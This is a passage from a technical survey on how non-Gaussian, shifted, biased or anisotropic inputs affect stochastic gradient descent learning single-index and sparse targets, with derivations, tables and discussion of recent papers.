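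For links with information exponent 2, this bound suggests SGD should escape from a random start. The Gaussian pull is proportional to m, and its error is of order 1/√d. Since m is also of order 1/√d at the start, the pull exceeds the error with constant probability. After that the overlap can grow, provided θ stays away from the axes, where the error is large.

Bruna and colleagues conjectured that it doesn't. With θ* and the start drawn at random and a step size of about 1/(d log d), they proposed that for every ξ > 0,

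P(‖θ_t‖₄² ≥ √(ξ log T / d) for some t ≤ T) ≤ C e^(−ξ²d).

The exact probability in the conjecture is too optimistic, because a random start can break the bound with a single entry of size (ξ log T/d)^(1/4). This happens with probability about e^(−√(ξd log T)/2), which for fixed ξ and large d is much larger than e^(−ξ²d). The conjectured tail came from treating Σᵢ aᵢ⁴ as approximately Gaussian, but large single entries make its tail heavier. The escape argument is largely unaffected, since it only needs sparse points to be rare.

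Gheissari and Jagannath's result on delocalized weights confirms the main idea. At this step size, it keeps every entry below d^(−3/8) for εd(log d)² steps, with probability tending to 1. The escape time that Bruna and colleagues expect is also of order d(log d)². But the result falls short of proving escape in two ways:

- The bound on the entries allows ‖θ‖₄² to be as large as d^(−3/8), and an error of that size could swamp the initial pull, which is of order d^(−1/2).
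- The constant ε may be too small. With small steps, phase retrieval needs a time of about (log d)/16 to escape, and the result covers ε log d for some unspecified ε.

Their version of SGD also doesn't rescale θ, though this difference seems minor.

Bruna and colleagues ran experiments on inputs with independent uniform coordinates. For the link ½(h₂ − h₃ − h₄ + h₅), which has exponent 2 and is not increasing, online SGD found θ* reliably, and the runs varied less than with Gaussian inputs. For the link h₃, Gaussian runs converged quickly, but uniform runs often stayed near m = 0. This doesn't contradict the universal curve, because escape with exponent 3 takes about d² samples, far beyond the number of steps the theorem covers. Near m = 0, corrections that vanish in the limit can also be as large as the signal.

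Bruna and colleagues also have a proof for exponents 1 and 2 that doesn't rely on the conjecture, but it requires every two-dimensional projection of the inputs to be within a distance of order 1/√d of a Gaussian. Coin flips don't meet this requirement, because their projection onto two coordinate axes has only four possible values.

### Training sets that SGD uses more than once

All of these results concern online SGD. Two papers from 2026 extend universality to SGD that makes several passes over a fixed training set of size proportional to d. *High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models* (Fan and Wang, 2026) derives the limiting dynamics for batches that are small compared with the training set.

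A few overlaps are no longer enough to describe training, because the weights become correlated with the examples already used to update them. The limit instead describes one typical weight and the student's weighted sum on one typical training example, with terms for the effect of earlier updates. SGD picks examples at random, so the number of times it has used a given example follows a Poisson distribution. With one example per step, about 37 per cent of the training set is still unused after as many steps as there are examples.

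The input coordinates must be independent, with mean zero, equal variances and finite moments of every order, but they can have different distributions. The limit is the same for all such distributions. The entries of the starting point and the target, suitably scaled, must also converge to a limiting distribution, which rules out targets concentrated on a few coordinates. The gradient function must also have bounded derivatives. Squared loss with a smooth enough activation of bounded slope meets this condition, but ReLU and the link z² do not.

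Fan and Wang also use their equations to illustrate that, when the number of samples is proportional to d, whether SGD can learn the target depends on the generative exponent rather than the information exponent. Since the equations are the same for all these inputs, the advantage of reusing data carries over from the Gaussian case.

*High-Dimensional Limit of Stochastic Gradient Flow via Dynamical Mean-Field Theory* (Nishiyama and Imaizumi, 2026) derives a universal limit for generalized linear models and two-layer networks of fixed width, assuming independent coordinates with light tails. The paper analyses a continuous-time approximation of SGD in which Brownian noise replaces the random choice of examples. Fan and Wang show that this approximation has a different limit from SGD unless the model is linear regression or the learning rate is very small. Nishiyama and Imaizumi's result is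 therefore less direct evidence about SGD, although their simulations agree with the result at low noise levels. *Long-time dynamics and universality of nonconvex gradient descent* (2025) studies the same question for gradient descent on non-convex losses.

### Dependent coordinates, kinks and wide networks

These proofs need the coordinates to be independent, not just uncorrelated. When xⱼ depends on the other coordinates, replacing it with an independent Gaussian can change the first- and second-order terms of the expansion, even if every pair of coordinates is uncorrelated. Gheissari and Jagannath allow the coordinates to have different distributions, as long as the means and variances agree, but describe independence as essential to their argument.

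Some kinds of dependence between coordinates are probably harmless. If each coordinate depends only on its neighbours, central limit theorems still apply to delocalized projections. Bruna and colleagues suggest extending their analysis to such inputs, with natural images in mind, where most of the dependence is between nearby pixels. But if a random factor multiplies all coordinates at once, as an image's contrast does, the projections are scale mixtures that remain non-Gaussian however delocalized they are.

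The smoothness condition excludes ReLU, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, but this restriction seems to be an artifact of the proof. For delocalized weights, θ·x is rarely very close to zero, so a slightly rounded ReLU, which the theorem covers, gives almost the same gradients. A proof for ReLU would still have to control the effect of the rounding as d grows.

The assumption of a fixed number of hidden units is a more serious limit. The constants in the central-limit bound depend on the number of projections, and a network with K units has K(K+1)/2 inner products among its weight vectors. When K grows in proportion to d, the number of inner products is of the same order as the number of weights. Even if each inner product stays close to its Gaussian value, the network's output, which sums all K units, may no longer be close to its own.

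## Why does non-Gaussianity matter most at the start of training?

When the information exponent s is 2 or more, the universal curve for product inputs is a flat line at m = 0, so we can't use it to work out how many samples online SGD needs to escape.

The escape depends on the pull towards θ*. With Gaussian inputs, this pull is of size d^(−(s−1)/2) at a random start. Non-Gaussian inputs change it by up to about 1/√d, even when θ and θ* are delocalized. At d = 10,000 this correction is at most about 0.01, while the Gaussian pull is about 1 for s = 1, 0.01 for s = 2 and 0.0001 for s = 3. The limiting curve leaves out the correction because it vanishes as d grows, but for s ≥ 2 the pull at the start vanishes too. Once m no longer shrinks with d, neither does the pull, and the correction hardly matters.

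### Magnifying the start

To see the escape, we can follow M = √d·m, which is about 1 in size at a random start. Rangriz (2025), in *Limit Theorems for Stochastic Gradient Descent in High-Dimensional Single-Layer Networks*, derives the limiting equation for M when the inputs are Gaussian, the step size is c/d and SGD does not rescale θ. M then follows an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which is a random walk with an added force proportional to M. For phase retrieval,

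dM/dt = 12(1 − R)M + noise, where R = |θ|².

R is usually below 1, in which case the force drives M away from zero and the overlap grows exponentially. But if the labels contain noise with variance above 4 and the step size is close to the largest stable value, R settles above 1 and the force pushes M back to zero.

For s ≥ 3, Rangriz shows that the force always pushes M back to zero. The pull towards θ* is too weak to appear on this time scale, which leaves only the shrinkage that stops the noise from making θ ever longer. That shrinkage also reduces the component along θ*.

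### Skewed inputs can change the odds

Gheissari and Jagannath also prove a theorem about these fluctuations, which complements their universality theorem. It assumes the link He_3 + He_2, which has exponent 2, a target proportional to (1, …, 1), independent input coordinates with non-zero skewness κ3, and a delocalized start. Under these assumptions, M follows a different process than it does with Gaussian inputs.

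Non-Gaussianity matters most at the start of training because of the change of scale from m to M. If non-Gaussian inputs add a term C/√d to dm/dt, that term vanishes as d grows. But dM/dt is √d times dm/dt, so the equation for M contains the constant C at every d.

Their proof makes the target's length ρ small, which causes a problem. For ρ < 1 the average of z·g(ρz) is 3ρ(ρ² − 1), so the link has a linear part and m = 0 is not a resting point, even with Gaussian inputs. The effect itself is real, and a direct calculation with a target of length one confirms it. Take θ* = (1, …, 1)/√d and SGD that rescales θ to length one. The projection θ*·x has skewness κ3/√d, so averages of products of He_2 and He_3 are no longer exactly zero. Collecting these terms gives, near m = 0,

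dm/dt ≈ 8m − 24κ3/√d, and therefore dM/dt ≈ 8M − 24κ3.

The overlap now grows only if M starts above 3κ3. If we ignore the noise in SGD, half of all random starts succeed with Gaussian inputs. When d is large, 27 per cent succeed if κ3 = 0.2, and 73 per cent if κ3 = −0.2. The runs that fail move to negative overlaps and end near m = −2/9. Here non-Gaussianity changes the chance of success, but the escape takes about the same number of samples in every case.

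This example works only if the target θ* lines up with the skew. The correction is proportional to Σᵢ aᵢ²bᵢ, where aᵢ and bᵢ are the entries of θ and θ*. If all the bᵢ equal 1/√d, the sum is 1/√d. If θ* is random, its positive and negative entries mostly cancel and the sum is about 1/d, which is too small to affect M in the limit.

### A general bound that stops at exponent 2

Bruna and colleagues have a result that doesn't assume independent coordinates. They measure how far the inputs are from Gaussian with a projected Wasserstein distance. The ordinary Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. For the projected version, we project the inputs onto every plane, compute the distance from each projection to a two-dimensional standard Gaussian, and take the largest value.

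They assume that this distance is at most a constant times 1/√d, that the inputs have light tails, and that the link is smooth with bounded slope. The pull towards θ* then differs from its Gaussian value by at most about 1/√d, up to logarithms, for every θ on the sphere.

For s = 2, as with product inputs, the Gaussian pull exceeds the error once m is a large enough multiple of 1/√d, again up to logarithms. For s = 3, the pull is proportional to m² and exceeds the error only when m is above about d^(−1/4). At d = 10,000 that threshold is 0.1, ten times the typical starting overlap, and a random start has an overlap that large with probability about 10⁻²³. The theorem therefore covers only s ≤ 2.

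Even then, the theorem needs a starting overlap of at least about √(κ log d/d), where κ depends on the link, the tails of the inputs and their distance from Gaussian. The chance that a random start meets this condition falls as a power of d. At d = 1,000, about one start in 230 meets it if κ = 1, and one in 10,000 if κ = 2. Bruna and colleagues don't know whether the condition is necessary or comes from their proof.

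The distance condition is also strict, because it fails if the inputs are far from Gaussian in even one plane. The empirical distribution of many more than d² Gaussian vectors satisfies it. Inputs drawn uniformly from a convex body are nearly Gaussian in most planes, but not necessarily in all.

### A calculation for the link He_3

The bound allows for the worst case. For a particular link and input distribution we can compute the correction exactly. Take He_3 and independent coordinates that all have the same symmetric distribution with variance 1, and write u = θ·x and v = θ*·x. The average of u³v³ is a sum over all ways of splitting the six factors into groups of two, four or six, where each group contributes a cumulant. The −3u and −3v in the Hermite polynomials cancel every term that pairs a u with a u or a v with a v. This leaves

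E[He_3(u)He_3(v)] = 6m³ + 9κ4 m Σᵢ aᵢ²bᵢ² + κ6 Σᵢ aᵢ³bᵢ³.

We can check the formula with coin flips, which have κ4 = −2 and κ6 = 16. If θ and θ* both equal (1, 0, …, 0), it gives 6 − 18 + 16 = 4. This is correct, because He_3(±1) = ∓2, and the square of either value is 4.

For random θ and θ*, Σᵢ aᵢ²bᵢ² is about 1/d. If m is about 1/√d, the first two terms are both of order d^(−3/2), and the κ6 term is smaller by a factor of about d. Differentiating the squared loss then gives, near m = 0,

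dm/dt ≈ 36(m² + κ4/(2d)).

The squared loss also contains E[He_3(u)²], which depends on θ through Σᵢ aᵢ⁴. For this link, however, that term's effect on the pull is smaller by a factor of about √d.

| Input coordinates | κ4 | Pull is positive when | Share of random starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | −2 | m > 1/√d | 16% |
| Uniform | −1.2 | m > 0.77/√d | 22% |
| Gaussian | 0 | m > 0 | 50% |
| Laplace | 3 | always | 100% |

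(With negative κ4, the pull is also positive at sufficiently negative m, but it only leads back to a resting point below zero. With Gaussian inputs, it leads back to zero.)

The threshold for coin flips is the same as for inputs on the sphere, which makes sense because every coin-flip vector has length exactly √d. In general, the variance of |x|² is (2 + κ4)d. When κ4 is negative, the lengths vary less than those of Gaussian inputs, which creates a trap near m = 0. When κ4 is positive, they vary more, which removes the trap.

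The table is also consistent with experiments by Bruna and colleagues, in which runs with uniform coordinates and the link h_3 often stayed near m = 0. They started every run with positive overlap, and the calculation predicts that only 44 per cent of such starts lie above the threshold.

For runs that start above the threshold, the pull is again of order m², so the calculation suggests that they need about d² samples, as with Gaussian inputs. This is not a proof, because the calculation ignores the noise in SGD, which can move a run across the threshold in either direction. It also assumes that θ stays delocalized for about d² steps, while Gheissari and Jagannath control the entries of θ only for order d log d steps.

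### The student's own term at higher exponents

The term E[g(u)²] in the squared loss doesn't involve θ*. With Gaussian inputs it is the same for every unit vector θ, so it has no effect. With independent symmetric coordinates and the link He_s, the same counting of groups gives

E[He_s(u)²] = s! + (s(s−1)/2)² (s−2)! κ4 Σᵢ aᵢ⁴ + smaller terms.

Gradient descent therefore also tries to change Σᵢ aᵢ⁴. The resulting force on θ has a component along θ* of about d^(−3/2), whose sign is effectively random at the start. For s = 4 this is as large as the Gaussian pull, and for s ≥ 5 it is larger. With coin-flip inputs, d = 1,000 and m = 1/√d, the sizes are:

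| Link | Gaussian pull | Typical pull from the student's own term |
|---|---|---|
| He_3 | 0.036 | 0.006 |
| He_4 | 0.006 | 0.045 |
| He_5 | 0.0012 | 0.37 |

When κ4 is negative, as for coin flips, the loss falls as Σᵢ aᵢ⁴ grows, so this force concentrates θ on a few coordinates. For He_5, if the student follows the average gradient, this takes time of order d, while finding θ* would take time of order d^(3/2), so the student would become sparse before it had learned anything about the target. This doesn't contradict the conjecture by Bruna and colleagues that SGD avoids sparse points, because they meant it for exponent 2, where training is much shorter.

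Maximising the average of y·g(θ·x) instead of minimising the squared error removes this force, because the student's own term is absent. The remaining corrections are of the same order as the Gaussian pull. They can still create a threshold, but they don't overwhelm the signal.

### Networks whose second layer sees non-Gaussian features

The same competition arises inside deeper networks even when the inputs are Gaussian. Dai and Bruna (2026), in *The Multiscale Single-Index Model*, study a network whose input is a d × d table of independent Gaussian numbers. The first layer applies one weight vector and an activation function to each of the d patches of the table. The second layer applies another weight vector and activation to the d results. The first activation makes these results non-Gaussian, but they are still independent of one another, so the second layer has product inputs.

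Both activations have exponent 1, and online SGD trains both layers at once on the squared loss. Each layer's overlap changes at a rate proportional to the other layer's overlap, so this rate is of order 1/√d at the start. The non-Gaussian corrections can be of the same order. The largest entry of the second-layer weights is about √(log d/d), so a bound based on it is slightly too weak to handle these corrections. Dai and Bruna instead use Σᵢ(|aᵢ| + |bᵢ|)³, where aᵢ and bᵢ are now the second-layer weights of the student and the teacher. They show that this sum stays close to 1/√d for long enough, and that from favourable starts, which occur with constant probability, both overlaps reach a constant after about d(log d)² samples.

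This is a complete proof of escape in a case where signal and correction start at the same size. Phase retrieval with product inputs lacked such a proof, and this one doesn't cover that problem. They state that their arguments still hold when the Gaussian table is replaced by one drawn from a well-behaved product distribution.

If the activations have exponent 2, the pull drops to about 1/d, but the paper's bound on the correction stays at 1/√d. In simulations with He_2 at d = 64, online SGD made no significant progress even with far more than d² samples, while the same network with a normalised GELU activation did learn.

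Depth has a similar effect. With K layers, the pull on each layer is of order d^(−(K−1)/2), but the student's own term can still contribute 1/√d. Dai and Bruna trained networks with 2, 3, 4 and 6 layers on inputs of about 17 million numbers, using 134 million examples. With the squared loss, only the two-layer network learned reliably. With the correlation loss, which lacks the student's own term, the deeper networks also made meaningful progress.

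*The Multiscale Single-Index Model* (Bruna, 2026), a companion paper on the correlation loss, explains why some algorithms don't have this problem. For a K-layer target, the average of the label times the input is a table of numbers containing the product of the K true directions, with an error of relative size 1/√d. A spectral method uses the whole table at once, so the error is harmless. SGD from a random start gets its signal only through the small overlaps, and for K ≥ 3 an unstructured error of that size could hide it. The paper therefore uses an Edgeworth expansion, which refines the central limit theorem with correction terms in powers of 1/√d. These corrections are combinations of a few simple products of vectors, and tracking them is enough to prove that SGD succeeds with about d^(K−1) samples from favourable starts.

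### What is known for exponents of 3 and above

As of late 2026, no theorem appears to give the number of samples online SGD needs to learn a single-index target with exponent 3 or more when the inputs are not rotationally symmetric. Chen and colleagues (2026) call inputs beyond the isotropic Gaussian an important open direction, because their analysis relies on exact Hermite orthogonality and rotational symmetry. Wei and colleagues describe even the results for rotationally symmetric inputs as a slight relaxation of the Gaussian assumption.

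The He_3 calculation suggests that the power of d stays the same for independent coordinates and delocalized targets, while the fraction of successful runs changes. For He_5 and the squared loss, it suggests that the power of d may change too. Nobody has proved either claim.

The difficulty comes more from online SGD than from the targets. When the target is He_3 along a random direction θ*, cubing the labels still gives a pull of order 1 toward θ* from the start, and a correction of order 1/√d is too small to reverse it. With coin-flip inputs at d = 1,000, the average of y³(θ*·x) is only about 3 per cent lower than with Gaussian inputs.

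## Can a shift or correlation in the inputs make a hard target easy?

The target He_3(θ*·x) is hard for online SGD because the average of z·He_3(z), which is E[z⁴] − 3E[z²], is zero when z is a standard Gaussian. If the inputs are Gaussian with a different mean or variance, this average is usually nonzero.

### Centring and whitening

Suppose x is Gaussian with mean α and covariance Σ, and write x = α + Σ^(1/2)z, where z is a standard Gaussian vector. The label g(θ*·x) is then g(σv + μ), where v is the projection of z onto a unit vector, μ = θ*·α, and σ² is the variance of θ*·x. Subtracting the mean and whitening the inputs therefore gives another single-index model with standard Gaussian inputs, but with a different link.

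For He_3, the first Hermite coefficient of the new link is

E[He_3(σv + μ)v] = 3σ(σ² + μ² − 1).

This is zero only if θ*·x has an average square of exactly 1. A shift of μ with unchanged variance makes it 3μ², and a variance 10 per cent too large with no shift makes it 0.31. Either change lowers the information exponent from 3 to 1. For an even link such as z², only a shift lowers the exponent to 1, because the link stays even when only the variance changes.

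Centring and whitening give the inputs zero mean and identity covariance, but they don't make non-Gaussian inputs Gaussian. An equal mixture of Gaussians with variances 1/2 and 3/2 is already isotropic, so the drop in He_4's exponent from 4 to 2 for those inputs comes from their non-Gaussianity. Most of the speed-ups in this section come from the mean or the covariance instead.

### A random shift

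Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2025), in *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions*, study inputs from N(α, I_d), where the entries of α are themselves independent standard Gaussians. The link only feels the shift μ = θ*·α, which is then a standard Gaussian number. For He_3,

He_3(z + μ) = He_3(z) + 3μHe_2(z) + 3μ²He_1(z) + μ³,

so the exponent is 1 unless μ is exactly zero. The same happens for z²e^(−z²), where no transformation of the labels lowers the exponent below 4. After a shift, its first Hermite coefficient is −0.043μ³e^(−μ²/3).

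An exponent of 1 helps only if the first coefficient is not tiny. Cornacchia and colleagues' main theorem bounds the chance that the coefficient's magnitude is below λ, for all links with bounded slope that are not close to a straight line. The stated bound, exp(−c log(1/λ)^(3/2)), is too strong. For the link |z|, the coefficient is 2Φ(μ) − 1, where Φ is the Gaussian distribution function. This is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, so the chance is proportional to λ, which exceeds the stated bound when λ is small. The algorithms need only a chance that goes to zero with λ, and this holds for any fixed link of this kind because the coefficient is an analytic function of μ that is not zero everywhere.

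### Using the shift to find the direction

When the learner knows the link, the algorithm has two stages. First it takes one large gradient step, using a batch of examples with shifted inputs. Then it runs ordinary online SGD on fresh examples with unshifted inputs. With about d log² d samples in total, it finds θ* with probability at least 1/2 − λ, for any λ > 0. (One line of the proof assumes d² log d samples, but the proof's own bound on the gradient noise shows that d log² d are enough.)

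The second stage drops the shift because the student's own shift, θ·α, changes whenever θ moves. A single step avoids this problem and brings m to a constant, after which online SGD needs only about d more samples.

This algorithm requires labels for both shifted and unshifted inputs, so the learner has to control the inputs, which is a stronger requirement than having data with a nonzero mean. *Multiple Random Oracles Are Better Than One* (2008) found a similar advantage for binary inputs, where the known lower bounds for learning parities with statistical queries no longer apply if the learner can query several input distributions.

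A simple average over shifted data alone is enough to find the direction θ*. The average of (y − E[y])(x − α) is the first Hermite coefficient times θ*, and the learner can estimate E[y] and α from the data. For He_3 with μ = 1, the signal in this average matches the noise at about 3.7d samples, compared with 110d for cubing the labels of unshifted data. For z²e^(−z²), the two match at about 18d samples, while efficient algorithms seem to need about d² samples without a shift.

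Cornacchia and colleagues describe their sample count as almost independent of the target. This is true of the power of d, but the constant depends on the target. For He_10 with μ = 1, the signal matches the noise only at about 2.3 million times d samples.

The success probability of 1/2 is probably too low, because it counts every start with a negative overlap as a failure. As in Wu's analysis, a positive pull at m = 0 can move the overlap from negative to positive. For He_3, this pull is proportional to the product of the student's and the teacher's first coefficients, 9(θ·α)²μ², which is never negative. For other links the product can be negative, but the learner could try the step in both directions and keep the better result.

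When the learner doesn't know the link function, Cornacchia and colleagues train a two-layer ReLU network whose units share one direction and differ only in their signs, biases and output weights. The network finds the direction with about d² log d samples and also learns the link function with about d³. They expect a smoother activation to need fewer samples.

### How small is the shift?

The shift is large in high dimensions, although Cornacchia and colleagues call it a small perturbation of the input distribution. With α drawn from N(0, I_d), the shift moves each coordinate by about one standard deviation, and α has length about √d. At d = 1,000 the new mean is about 32 standard deviations from the old one in the direction of α, so a single input is enough to tell the two distributions apart.

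The shift has to be this long because its direction is random. A shift of length 1 along θ* would give μ = 1, but a random shift of length ρ gives a μ of only about ρ/√d. For He_3 at d = 1,000, using the simple average:

| Typical shift per coordinate | Length of α | First coefficient, 3μ² | Samples at which signal matches noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 3 | 3,700 |
| 0.32 | 10 | 0.3 | 88,000 |
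| 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.03 | 6.9 million |
| 0.032 | 1 | 0.003 | 670 million |

Online SGD needs about a million samples without any shift, ignoring constants, so the last two rows gain nothing.

SGD itself barely notices a shift of fixed length. If the student knows μ and uses the link He_3(z + μ), the pull near m = 0 is

18μ⁴ + 72μ²m + 36m².

When μ and m are both about 1/√d, the last term is the largest by a factor of order √d. Although the information exponent is 1, training behaves as if it were 3. The shift begins to matter when μ is about d^(−1/4), which requires |α| to be about d^(1/4), or 5.6 at d = 1,000. The theorem also holds if each coordinate moves by a smaller fixed amount, such as 0.1, but with worse constants, as in the table.

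The shift must also be independent of the target. For any fixed μ, the link He_3(z − μ) still has exponent 3 when the inputs are shifted by μ. Every input distribution of this kind has its own hard targets, but a random shift is unlikely to be one that makes a given target hard.

### Biased bits

The same effect occurs with binary inputs. Let each xᵢ be +1 or −1, independently, and let the label be the parity x₁x₂x₃. If both values are equally likely, the label is uncorrelated with each bit and with the product of any two bits, so the learner must find all three bits at once and the leap complexity is 3.

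Now suppose every bit has mean b. Write xᵢ = b + szᵢ, where s = √(1 − b²) and zᵢ has mean zero and variance one. Multiplying out gives

x₁x₂x₃ = b³ + b²s(z₁ + z₂ + z₃) + bs²(z₁z₂ + z₁z₃ + z₂z₃) + s³z₁z₂z₃.

Each relevant bit now has a correlation of b²√(1 − b²) with the label, and the irrelevant bits have none. The learner can find the three bits one at a time, so the leap complexity is 1. To pick them out, their correlation has to exceed the largest of d random fluctuations, which takes about 2 log d samples divided by the square of the correlation. At d = 1,000:

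| Mean of each bit, b | Correlation with the label | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 300 |
| 0.25 | 0.061 | 3,800 |
| 0.1 | 0.0099 | 140,000 |
| 0.02 | 0.0004 | 86 million |

Computer scientists knew about this long before the work on neural networks. *Decision trees are PAC-learnable from most product distributions* (Kalai and Teng, 2008) gave a polynomial-time algorithm for learning decision trees of polynomial size when each bit has a random probability of being 1, for example between 0.49 and 0.51. Nobody knew such an algorithm for fair bits. The approach follows smoothed analysis, which studies how an algorithm performs after a small random change to a worst-case input. *ID3 Learns Juntas for Smoothed Product Distributions* (2019) proves a similar result for ID3, a standard heuristic for building decision trees, when the label depends on about log d bits.

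Cornacchia and colleagues extend the idea to neural networks. The label can be any function of k unknown bits, with k fixed, and the mean of each input bit is drawn uniformly at random between −η and η. They prove that, with high probability, every relevant bit has a correlation of order η^(k−1) or more with the label. A two-layer ReLU network then learns the function with about d² samples, up to logarithmic factors. Training updates the first layer once and then the second layer until it converges.

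The power of d is the same for every k, but the constants grow like η^(−k) or faster. If η shrinks towards zero, the count eventually returns to its value for fair bits, about d^(k−1) for the hardest functions. Some targets also remain hard for any fixed set of biases. For example, if every bit has mean b, (x₁ − b)(x₂ − b)(x₃ − b) is hard, though it would be easy with fair bits.

In an experiment closer to ordinary training, Cornacchia and colleagues trained all the weights of a 512-unit network together on the target x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂⋯x₆. With fair bits, the test error fell at first and then plateaued. With η = 0.5, the plateau disappeared, and the training time grew more slowly with d. The network probably used the bits it had already found to find later ones. At η = 0.5, the correlation between x₄ and the label is a product of five biases, typically about 0.0002, but once the network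 has found x₁, x₂ and x₃, finding x₄ depends on a product of only two biases, about 0.03.

### Leap complexity for other distributions

The leap complexity defined earlier has separate versions for fair bits and Gaussian inputs. *On the Complexity of Learning Sparse Functions with Statistical and Gradient Queries* (Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro, 2024) gives a single definition that covers every distribution with independent, identically distributed coordinates. It applies when the label depends on a few unknown coordinates.

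A set U of relevant coordinates is detectable if there are functions Tᵢ, each with mean zero, for which

E[T(y) ∏ Tᵢ(xᵢ)] ≠ 0,

where the product runs over the coordinates in U. The allowed functions T depend on the algorithm. For the squared loss, T(y) = y. The leap is then defined as before, with detectable sets in place of the products. Joshi and colleagues proved that for each type of algorithm, the number of statistical queries divided by the square of their tolerance must be about d^leap, and that this is also enough.

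With biased bits, z₁ alone is enough to detect the first bit of a parity, so the leap is 1. The leap is also 1 when the target is He_3 of one unknown coordinate of a Gaussian input, because T₁ can be He_3. There are only d coordinates to test, whereas a single-index model can depend on any direction on the sphere. A standard network doesn't benefit from having fewer candidates, because its random starting weights have no preferred axes. For the same reason, Joshi and colleagues (2024) note that such a network needs at least order d samples to learn a parity, although order log d would be enough for an algorithm that tests the coordinates.

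Changing the loss can have the same effect as changing the inputs. Take four fair bits and let the label be

y = x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₄ + x₁x₃x₄ + x₂x₃x₄.

The leap for the squared loss is 3, because the average of y·x₁ is zero. But the average of sign(y)·x₁ is −1/8, and the gradient of the absolute loss |f(x) − y| contains this sign, so the leap for that loss is 1. Joshi and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer networks on a similar target with d up to 500. Online SGD learned the target in a number of steps proportional to d with the absolute loss, but the number of steps grew faster than d with the squared loss. A different loss can't help with a single parity, because a parity's label has only two values and any function of such a label is linear in it.

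### Bits that depend on one another

Selecting bits by their correlation with the label can fail when the bits are not independent. Suppose the label is the parity x₁x₂x₃ of biased bits, and x₄ is a copy of x₁ with 10 per cent of its values flipped at random. Then x₄ has 80 per cent of x₁'s covariance with the label, so it may be selected even though it is not part of the parity.

*Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields* (Chandrasekaran and Klivans, 2025) solves this for bits linked by a dependency graph, where each bit is independent of the rest once we know its neighbours' values. The algorithm measures the correlation between a bit and the label only among inputs that agree on all of that bit's neighbours. For x₄, this means fixing x₁, which removes the correlation. For a relevant bit, the correlation is clear for at least one setting of the neighbours, with high probability over a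 random change to the bits' individual biases.

The algorithm runs in polynomial time if the label depends on at most about log d bits and each bit has at most about log d neighbours in the graph. This answers a question open since 2009. The algorithm uses the graph explicitly, or first learns it from unlabelled data. Gradient descent does not obviously do anything comparable.

### Extra variance along the target

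For Gaussian inputs, correlation between coordinates means a covariance matrix other than the identity. Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-Based Feature Learning under Structured Data*, study the spiked covariance

Σ = (I + κppᵀ)/(1 + κ),

where p is a unit vector. The inputs have 1 + κ times as much variance along p as in any perpendicular direction. They divide θ*·x by its standard deviation before applying the link, so the covariance can't change the link's exponent. It can still change the overlap at the start of training.

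The relevant overlap is now the correlation between the student's and the teacher's weighted sums. Write q = p·θ* for the alignment between the spike and the target. The correlation is

[m + κ(θ·p)q] / √((1 + κ(θ·p)²)(1 + κq²)).

At d = 1,000, with m and θ·p both equal to 1/√d at the start, this gives:

| Spike size κ | q = 1 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.03 (a random spike) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
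| 6 | 0.083 | 0.080 | 0.037 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.12 |

If the spike points along θ* and κ = d^r with r < 1, the starting correlation is about d^(−(1−r)/2). Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues analyse gradient flow on a fixed training set, where isotropic inputs require about d^s samples for s ≥ 3. With the spike, about d^(s−(s−3)r) samples are needed, which approaches d³ for every such s as r approaches 1. If the algorithm also multiplies the gradient by the inverse covariance, the number is about d^(s−(s−1)r), which approaches d.

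These gains require a very strong spike. When κ = d, half of the inputs' total variance lies along p, so p can be found from the inputs alone. For a moderate, well-aligned spike, estimating p from unlabelled data and starting training there works better. The starting overlap is then a constant, and about d samples are enough if training also uses the inverse covariance.

Whitening the inputs before choosing a random start would remove the advantage, because the start would again have an overlap of 1/√d. The method with the inverse covariance avoids this by choosing the start in the original coordinates.

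### Training that ignores the covariance

An aligned spike can also prevent learning. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues prove this for a ReLU student with the squared loss, trained by an algorithm that rescales θ to length one. For s > 2 and spikes of size up to order d^((s−2)/(s−1)), the overlap never rises above order 1/√d, even when the spike lies exactly along θ* and the algorithm has infinitely many samples.

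The cause is the student's own term in the squared loss, which also caused trouble with non-Gaussian inputs. For a ReLU unit, the average squared output is half the variance of θ·x, and with an aligned spike this is

(1 + κm²)/(2(1 + κ)).

One term in the loss grows with m, so minimising the loss pushes m down with a force proportional to m, while the pull towards the target is only proportional to m^(s−1). For s = 4 and d = 1,000, the theorem covers spikes up to order 100. Dividing the student's weighted sum by its standard deviation, as in batch normalisation, makes the term constant, so it no longer pushes m down and traps training.

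Braun, Minh and Imaizumi (2025), in *Learning a Single Index Model from Anisotropic Data*, prove that plain online SGD succeeds without knowledge of the covariance. They also use a ReLU student, but they never rescale θ, and they maximise the correlation between predictions and labels instead of minimising the squared error. The change of loss probably matters more than the free length of θ, which they emphasise, because the new loss has no term that depends only on the student.

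Their sample count depends on an effective dimension D, the total variance of the inputs divided by the variance along θ*. If θ* is an eigenvector of the covariance, the starting correlation is about 1/√D, and the sample counts are the same as for isotropic inputs, with D in place of d. For d = 1,000 and a spike aligned with θ* with κ = 6, D is 144, so the count for s = 4 falls from a billion to 3 million. In a simulation with this spike, the link He_2 and 40,000 samples, SGD learned much faster than with isotropic inputs.

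### When the covariance does not help

The spike improves the starting correlation only if κq is larger than 1, because the second term in the numerator must exceed m. For a random spike, q is about 1/√d, so κ has to exceed √d. If the spike is exactly perpendicular to θ*, D is d + κ and the starting correlation falls to about 1/√(d + κ), because the strong variance along p only adds noise. The guarantee of Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues also gets worse when alignment is weak, by a factor of κ² unless the algorithm uses the inverse covariance.

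More generally, when θ* is an eigenvector, the starting correlation is about the square root of the fraction of the total variance that lies along θ*. Suppose d = 1,000 and the variances along the eigenvectors are 1, 1/2, 1/3, down to 1/1,000. A target along the first eigenvector starts at 0.37, one along the hundredth at 0.037 and one along the last at 0.012. With isotropic inputs every target starts at 0.032, so the uneven variances help only targets along the first 133 eigenvectors. A target along the last eigenvector should be harder to learn than in the isotropic theory. Braun and colleagues exclude such targets by assuming that the variance along θ* is at least a constant fraction of the largest variance.

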